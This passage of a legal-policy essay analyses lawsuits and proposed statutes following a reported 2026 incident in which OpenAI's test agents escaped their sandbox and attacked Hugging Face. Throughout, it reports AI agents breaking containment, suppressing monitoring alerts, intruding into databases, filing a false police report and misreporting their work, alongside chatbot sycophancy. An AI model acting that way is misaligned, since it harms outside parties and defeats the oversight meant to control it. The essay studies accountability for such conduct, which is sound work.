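There are at least two replies. First, OpenAI's first account calls only the other model "pre-release", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. A test of Sol is therefore hard to describe as research before release, although the test used a version with fewer restraints than customers get. Second, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of the model, as well as from its sale or use. The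 mention of development would mean little if all development were exempt.

A regulator might add that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. This is a weaker argument, because that phrase in the Act refers to planned trials, and OpenAI was trying to keep its test contained. The exemption is also sensible, because developers would test less if testing a dangerous model carried more legal risk than releasing it untested. In early December 2026 the European Commission's investigations were still being planned, so no official ruling supported either side's reading.

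### Claims that do not depend on a user

Product liability can protect bystanders as well as customers, but it generally requires that the product was commercially distributed. A prototype that OpenAI had never distributed carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, with help from copies of Sol that OpenAI was running itself with reduced safeguards. Proving that training had made these models dangerous would be close to proving a design defect, but the claim would very likely fail because neither the prototype nor those copies of Sol were for sale. The claimant would then have to rely on the doctrines in the table.

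| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Likely defence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares | The attack harmed a few companies, and it is over | Complaint filed 16 November 2026 |
| California, unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | OpenAI's statements about safety were true or too general to mislead | Same complaint |
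| Iowa, count on agent testing | Probably a deceptive or unfair practice connected with sales or advertising | An internal test is not a sale | Petition filed 14 October 2026 |
| Public Citizen and others, unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost the claimants money or property | The claimants lost nothing, and courts should leave AI policy to legislators | Complaint from November 2026 |
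| Negligence | A duty, carelessness, causation and a kind of loss the law compensates | The flaw was unknown, and the loss was purely financial | Open to the victims of the attack |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | A high risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove, from an uncommon activity | Care would have prevented the attack | Not among the claims of California or Public Citizen |

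#### California's nuisance claim

A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, and California lets public officials sue to end one. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them.

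Companies often defeat nuisance claims about products by arguing that they lost control of the product when they sold it. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly for that reason. OpenAI can't make this argument, because it was running the models on its own computers. In this respect the claim resembles a traditional complaint about a factory whose fumes drift onto a neighbour's land, except that the models' actions were directed at a particular target.

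The public right is harder to establish. Hugging Face is one private company, and a wrong against one company is normally a private dispute. California tries to answer this by describing a continuing danger. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges intrusions into databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government health databases. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

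That number is the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and no court has made a finding on it. It also means little unless we know how serious each incident was, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that copies patients' records might each count as one loss of control. As of late July, OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but its review was still going on. California accuses the company of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. If the judge lets the case proceed, the state can demand those details, which may show whether the incidents amount to a danger to the public or were mostly minor failures.

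OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky legal defence because OpenAI would be conceding that the laboratories know about the problem. OpenAI's stronger point is that it has since tightened its safeguards, so a judge may see less need for an order. The state will answer with OpenAI's own report from early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

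Florida had used the nuisance theory against OpenAI before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists public nuisance, negligence and strict liability among ten counts filed in June. That suit is about ChatGPT, so OpenAI can point to users' choices, which it can't do in the Hugging Face case.

#### Promises about safety

California's other claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, even as it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attorney general has to show only that these assurances were likely to deceive, not that anyone lost money by relying on them.

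The penalty for each violation is at most $2,500. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

But the wrong here is the misleading statement, not the escape. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting individual misleading communications to doctors and patients. If a state can count web pages and policy documents the same way, the penalties could be large.

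A laboratory that ran equally dangerous tests but promised nothing would not be liable under this theory, because it would have deceived nobody. The state therefore needs the "unfair" or "unlawful" parts of the statute, or the nuisance claim, to address the testing itself.

Other states have also started from consumer protection. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They demanded that it stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely, and that it preserve its records. The demand to preserve records is probably more useful, because later suits will depend on internal logs and on the prototype itself. OpenAI has locked the prototype away but not deleted it, so an expert could in principle rerun it.

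Alabama then opened its own investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state suits filed on 14 October, which mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about the safety of its products. All of them mention rogue agents, but Iowa went furthest by adding a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If that count rests on the state's consumer fraud statute, Iowa has to connect the tests to the sale or advertising of something. Hugging Face bought nothing from OpenAI in this affair, so Iowa's best connection may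 be that OpenAI sells its models partly on their safety and claims to know from the tests that they are safe.

#### The suit against five developers

Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other non-profit organisations have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They want an injunction but no damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack and lists other incidents. It alleges that OpenAI's models tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. It also alleges that one Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and that another got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

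These incidents concern only two of the five defendants. To support their case against the other three, the claimants cite the companies' own predictions of disaster. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly. Such remarks are good evidence that the companies know of a danger, but they do not show that Google, for instance, has done anything unlawful.

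Standing is the other obstacle, because since 2004 private claimants under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the defendant's conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts resources from its existing work to respond to the practice, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. An AI safety group might meet the test this way. The developers will also argue that a judge should not design rules for an entire industry, and an order broad enough to "stop" five companies would give that argument some force.

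The request for an injunction does make sense, however, because a right to collect damages after a catastrophe is worth little if nobody can pay them. The claimants quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

#### Ordinary negligence

The victims of the attack could sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product, a sale or a broken promise. The timeline would be their main evidence. By 5 July OpenAI had seen two warnings in nine days, the second serious enough to take a service offline. Two days later it restarted the tests. The warnings support California's claim that the attack was foreseeable, or at least that the general danger was, if not the target.

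OpenAI would answer, perhaps correctly, that the models used a flaw nobody had known about, that it had already fixed the weaknesses it found, and that testing for dangerous abilities protects the public. But it also concedes in its technical report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. And it estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

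California courts do not allow safety improvements made after a harm to be used as evidence of carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make them. A jury there might therefore never hear about the new monitor for that purpose. This rule does not cover the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, because that advice came before the harm.

The type of loss could defeat the claim even if OpenAI was careless. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a storage site drove thousands of households from their homes, and nearby businesses lost customers. California's highest court refused to let the businesses recover their losses because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because the intruders got inside its machines and it had to rebuild some of them. It would still have to persuade a court that a compromised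 computer counts as damaged property. OpenAI could also ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Hugging Face for the flaws in its systems, and to the people who left login details exposed.

Laws against hacking seem to fit better, but the apparent lack of intent is a problem. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack the targets in the test, and nothing suggests they intended an attack on Hugging Face. The Texas ban on manipulation fails to cover the flattery case for much the same reason.

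#### Abnormally dangerous activities

The strict liability that applies to blasting also covers a few other activities. The English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) did much to shape it. Water escaped from a mill owner's new reservoir through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable without proof that he had been careless. *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) reached a similar result in California, after an exterminator's poison gas seeped out of a basement and injured a man who worked in the building.

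A sandbox that fails to contain a hacking model is somewhat like the reservoir or the basement, because the victim is a stranger who had no say in the risk and very few companies run tests of hacking models. But the modern American rule is about physical harm, and stolen data and a server that has to be rebuilt are not obvious examples. The claim would be much stronger if an escaped model shut down a hospital's equipment.

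The rule also applies only if the danger remains when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car. The court reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could cite that case and its own experiments, in which ordinary instructions made the behaviour far rarer.

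If OpenAI argues that known and fairly cheap precautions would have worked, it strengthens a negligence claim. If it argues instead that no precaution could have contained these models, it comes close to describing an abnormally dangerous activity and to agreeing with Public Citizen that no reliable method of control exists. A developer can plead both arguments in the alternative, but it would have trouble convincing a jury of both.

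## Repair the rule

No statute covers what happened to Hugging Face, so it would have to rely on old cases about reservoirs and poison gas. The man in the flattery case is little better off. A legislature that wants to reach such harms can change the mental state that a rule requires, make developers test their models, enforce existing consumer-protection law, regulate the largest companies directly, or write new liability rules.

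### Replace intent with knowledge

Texas's ban on encouraging self-harm misses the flattery case because it requires intent, so the smallest repair is to change that requirement. A drafter could write:

> A person may not operate an artificial intelligence system, or offer it to others, if the person knows, or would know from reasonable testing, that the system in foreseeable use creates a substantial risk of serious physical, psychological or financial harm. This rule does not apply if the person has taken reasonable steps to reduce that risk.

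The phrase "reasonable testing" matters because a rule that required actual knowledge would reward developers for not testing. "Operate" includes a developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers, and "financial" covers the company whose agent lied about its backup. The last clause protects a developer that has done what it can about a tendency nobody knows how to remove.

The legislature could go further and ban harmful effects whatever the developer knew. That would cover the first people harmed by a tendency nobody had discovered. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will harm somebody however carefully its developer trains it, so the only sure way to obey the ban would be to stop the chatbot from talking to people in distress. For that reason, harmful effects are a better basis for compensation than for a ban.

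The knowledge rule covers the flattery and deceiving-agent cases once tests have revealed the tendency, or would have revealed it if they had been run. It covers the test-escape case if there were earlier signs, as there were at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule burdens everyone who operates or offers a model, including a three-person company with a companion app. A drafter can reduce that burden by letting a deployer rely on its supplier's test results unless the deployer has altered the model or has reason to doubt the results.

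The rule applies to a developer's decision to keep running a model with a discoverable fault. Developers can fairly object that nobody can fully control a model's behaviour, but they do control that decision, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. They can also fairly object that "substantial" is vague. An agency could make the rule more precise by publishing the failure rates it considers too high.

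Speech law is a more serious obstacle. Incitement falls outside the First Amendment only if the speaker means to incite, so Texas's intent requirement keeps its ban close to an established exception. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove at least recklessness before punishing someone for threats, because people might otherwise stay silent for fear of prosecution. If a court treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech, it could strike down a rule that punishes a developer for a risk it merely should have known about. A cautious drafter would reserve penalties for developers that knew of the risk or recklessly ignored it, and let a judge order the others to test and fix their models.

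### Make developers test and disclose

The knowledge rule leaves open what counts as reasonable testing. A legislature could specify it:

> At least every three months, and before any change likely to substantially alter a model's behaviour, a developer must
> (a) measure how often each model it offers or runs endorses users' false beliefs, misreports its own work, or acts outside its assigned task;
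> (b) include long conversations and multi-step tasks in those tests;
> (c) compare the results with a published specification of how the model should behave;
> (d) publish the results for models it offers, and report the results for its other models to the regulator; and
> (e) keep a working copy of each released version for five years.

The regular interval follows a suggestion by Ball and Ramakrishnan. If a law requires disclosure for each new model, somebody has to decide whether a retrained or combined model is new, and developers change their models constantly. A deadline every three months makes that question much less important. Ball and Ramakrishnan also sketch, without endorsing, a rule requiring a large developer to keep a current, public model specification for everything it offers. One document could cover all its models, as OpenAI's already did.

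Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, written during the debate over California's 2024 bill, also favours mandatory specifications. It quotes Sam Altman's view that it is useful to be clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision", and suggests that a developer could reasonably bear more liability for harm from behaviour it intended. That distinction helps little in the three cases, because no developer intended the flattery, the false report or the escape.

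A specification is more useful as a standard to enforce. Suppose a developer specifies that its agent will misreport its work in no more than 1 task in 1,000. A regulator runs 10,000 comparable tasks and finds 40 false reports, where the limit would allow about 10. If failures are independent, a model that met the limit would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that many. The regulator can prove the violation without showing what anyone at the company knew or wanted.

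Developers could respond by promising very little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complied by publishing a bare-bones, general document. So a drafter has to list the behaviours that a specification must cover and require a number for each. Even then, a developer whose chatbot validates delusions in 12 per cent of conversations obeys the law if it specifies and publishes that figure. Disclosure lets the deployer in the flattery case choose another model and gives the victim evidence, but it does not forbid the behaviour.

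Developers would pay for the tests, and the cost would be hardest on small ones. If a round of tests costs $500,000 (an invented figure), four rounds a year cost $2 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, but it could be a startup's entire revenue. Exempting small developers would solve this, but their models can flatter people too. A free public set of tests that any developer can run cheaply would leave a smaller gap in the rule's coverage.

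Forcing companies to disclose information also raises a free speech problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts are more willing to accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. A model's measured rate of false reports is probably such a fact. A rule requiring a company to explain which political beliefs its model should correct would be much easier to challenge.

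### Enforce consumer-protection law

Under existing law, states can sue a company that misdescribes its models. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states challenge OpenAI's safety claims, particularly those made to parents, and accuse it of falsely calling its product "trustworthy and reliable".

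The complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. The ratings are the better target because a court can compare them with the app's responses to children, while "trustworthy" is close to ordinary sales talk. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI has called the GPT-4o update a mistake, which weakens the charge of deliberate manipulation, but a claim about misleading safety assurances generally does not depend on that motive.

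This approach reaches the flattery case if the developer promised safety or the practice was unfair. It may reach the deceiving-agent case if the developer claimed the agent was reliable. An attorney general can often seek penalties there even where a business could not sue as a consumer. The approach reaches the test-escape case mainly through what the company told the public about its tests. The developer pays the penalties and taxpayers fund the investigation, but the injured person may get nothing unless the court also orders restitution.

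Mandatory disclosure and a rule against deceptive claims work better together than apart. A company can avoid the deception rule by making no promises, but a developer that must publish its failure rates cannot stay silent, and a false rate would itself be deceptive.

### Regulate the company

None of these rules lets a regulator continuously monitor what happens inside a laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample $1 billion spending trigger could. It counts what a company spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. They argue that legislators can follow changes in a company's spending more easily than changes in its models. The high threshold also spares startups and lets a limited number of regulators concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

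The trigger leaves open what those firms must do. At a minimum, they might have to disclose dangerous tendencies they discover, including in models they have not released. Stricter rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for risky decisions. At the extreme, regulators could supervise laboratories as closely as nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse some form of transparency but do not choose among the stricter options.

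A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit that they have less of an answer for dangerous models from companies below the threshold.

Congress has a bill of roughly this kind. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes tiers based on spending by a company and its affiliates over 36 months. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that period and has revenue above $50 million. At steady spending, Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would be $3 billion over the same period, so the bill covers smaller companies than their sample wording does. But it applies only to companies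 that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it keeps the compute test they criticise. A company that combined many smaller models into one dangerous system could fall outside the bill.

The bill fits the test-escape case well. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and "loss of control" would be a reportable incident even if it injured no one. SB 53 requires an injury, which kept it from covering much of the attack on Hugging Face. The government could also suspend internal use of a model, but only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

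Because the bill focuses on disasters, it is nearly useless in the flattery and deceiving-agent cases, where the harm happens to one person or company at a time. A drafter could fix this by adding the testing duty for the companies the bill already covers.

The quality of the auditors is another weak point. Bullock warns that under Illinois's new law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to cause the least trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license auditors, and the largest developers would have to give them access to unredacted records. This should help if the Commerce Department takes licensing seriously.

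### Legislate liability

A regulator's fines do not compensate anyone, so some legislators want to change liability law too. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and defective products.

The bill settles two disputes that could otherwise end a claim early. It treats an AI system as a product, and its definition of "design" includes training, the choice of training data, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Unintended flattery would therefore count as part of the design. The man in the flattery case would usually still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

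The bill covers financial injury, which seems to remove the main obstacle in the deceiving-agent case. But the section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. "Individual" ordinarily means a human being, so the company that lost its records might be unable to sue, even though the bill's headings mention harm to businesses. Hugging Face would have the same problem, and would also have trouble with the rules on defects, which concern a product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution". Both gaps look like drafting errors that a few words could fix.

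Developers would bear most of the cost. A court would normally dismiss a deployer from the case if it had not modified or misused the model, but the deployer would take the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. A small company that builds on a free overseas model would therefore carry a large risk. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, which would protect deployers from some of the one-sided clauses they now have to accept. According to its findings, the bill avoids "implicating expressive speech", but a finding by Congress does not settle whether the bill is constitutional.

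Other proposals have similar aims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft with very similar claims and an added duty of care for chatbots. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a bill that addresses the test-escape case. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

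#### The argument that AI is not a product

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht thinks this whole approach is mistaken. He argues that the same capability can make a model both an excellent tutor and useful to criminals, yet a developer that loses a lawsuit gets no credit for the pupils its model taught. He also argues that as agents become more autonomous, their actions become harder to attribute to a developer or a user. Citing Ball, he adds that strict liability could halt deployment, because a developer that cannot predict a model's actions cannot reduce the risk by being careful. He would instead regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it.

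The point about benefits is weaker for trained dispositions than for capabilities. A court that weighs risks and benefits counts what users would lose from a safer design, but a tutor does not need to flatter its pupils or lie about its work. Autonomy is a better argument against blaming the user than against blaming the developer, which chose the training and can measure the failure rate. Leicht is right that product rules generally don't cover models a company uses internally, as the test-escape case shows. That is a good reason to regulate companies as well, but it doesn't justify denying a claim to the man in the flattery case.

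### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Leicht also doubts that the threat of punishment will restrain a company desperate to win a race. Even a less desperate company has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 million.

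Expected harm: $1 trillion / 10,000 = $100 million

Expected damages: $100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million

A containment system that costs $50 million and removes the risk would be a bargain for society, but a developer that considered only its legal bills would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer would charge more for a test without containment. But insurers have to be willing to sell the cover, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole industry may be unable to. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants quote that warning from the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November 2026, before selling shares to the public. Companies list many risks in such documents to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, if no insurer will offer full cover, a law requiring it would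 amount to a ban. American nuclear law offers a compromise, in which plant operators buy the available private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident.

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He would combine strict liability for harm from dangerous AI with punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement.

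In the example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the damage, which leaves $90 million of expected harm that it can ignore. If a near miss is 100 times as likely as the disaster, it has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and the punitive award should be:

$90 million × 100 = $9 billion

The developer would then face the full expected cost of $100 million and would buy the containment system. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of accident Weil has in mind, so his proposal fits the test-escape case best. It would reach the flattery and deceiving-agent cases only if a court or legislature regarded an ordinary chatbot or office agent as dangerous enough for strict liability.

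But nobody knows the probabilities. The award would be $90 billion, nearly everything the developer owns, if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, but $900 million if it were 1 in 100,000. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs a reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the victim lost $20 million, a $9 billion award would be 450 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and a developer whose model causes an accident may not have.

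### The repairs compared

| Repair | Flattery case | Deceiving-agent case | Test-escape case | Who pays first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in place of intent | Yes, if testing would reveal the tendency | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if there were earlier signs | Whoever operates or offers the model | Speech law |
| Testing and disclosure | Reveals the flattery but does not forbid it | Reveals the false reports but does not forbid them | Gives the regulator a warning | Developers | Vague specifications |
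| Consumer-protection suits | Yes, if the developer promised safety or acted unfairly | Possibly, if it advertised reliability | Mainly through public promises | The company that made the claims | Companies can stop promising |
| Rules for the largest companies | Only with an added testing duty | Only with an added testing duty | Yes | The largest developers | Smaller companies escape |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Doubtful, because a company may be unable to sue | Mostly no | Developers, or deployers if the developer cannot pay | Damages stop at the company's assets |
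| Weil's near-miss damages | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Developers and their insurers | Unknown probabilities |

### Federal pre-emption

A state that adopts any of these repairs has to consider whether Congress will override its rule, which is called pre-emption. Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain that each state could define sycophancy differently and require its own test. Ball warns in a draft federal statute that conflicting state rules on training and release especially burden startups and open-source projects.

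The conflict over rules for developers has so far been smaller than that suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, that modest ones following industry practice have passed, and that four measures for developers appear repeatedly. States could reduce the burden further by accepting one another's test reports. A single federal standard at least as good as the state rules it replaced would be simpler still.

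Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. President Trump has issued an executive order intended to challenge and pre-empt state AI regulation. The order does not stop injured people from suing, as the lawyer Lena Kempe points out in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026).

The bills differ in how much state law they would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the Great American AI Act, a June proposal by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte. Bullock quotes its ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included setting training objectives and evaluating a model before release, so the ban would probably have blocked state laws requiring such evaluations.

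In July the same sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would block new state requirements for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but preserve rules on use and laws that protect minors. It went to committee on 23 July, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI LEAD Act is also in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

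Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the change, though a federal standard could follow.

Ordinary tort claims would probably survive these bills, because negligence and product liability apply to everyone, and both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act exempt generally applicable laws. Ball's draft is clearer because it lists common law and consumer protection among the state powers it preserves.

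But such an exemption does not guarantee that a court will allow a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. A federal statute expressly preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court held that hers conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate decision to let carmakers choose among safety devices. If a federal agency approves a range of methods for training and testing models, a developer will cite *Geier* against anyone who argues that it should have used a different method. A drafter who wants to preserve the claim in the flattery case should therefore state that federal approval sets a minimum and does not excuse a developer that knew its approved method was failing.
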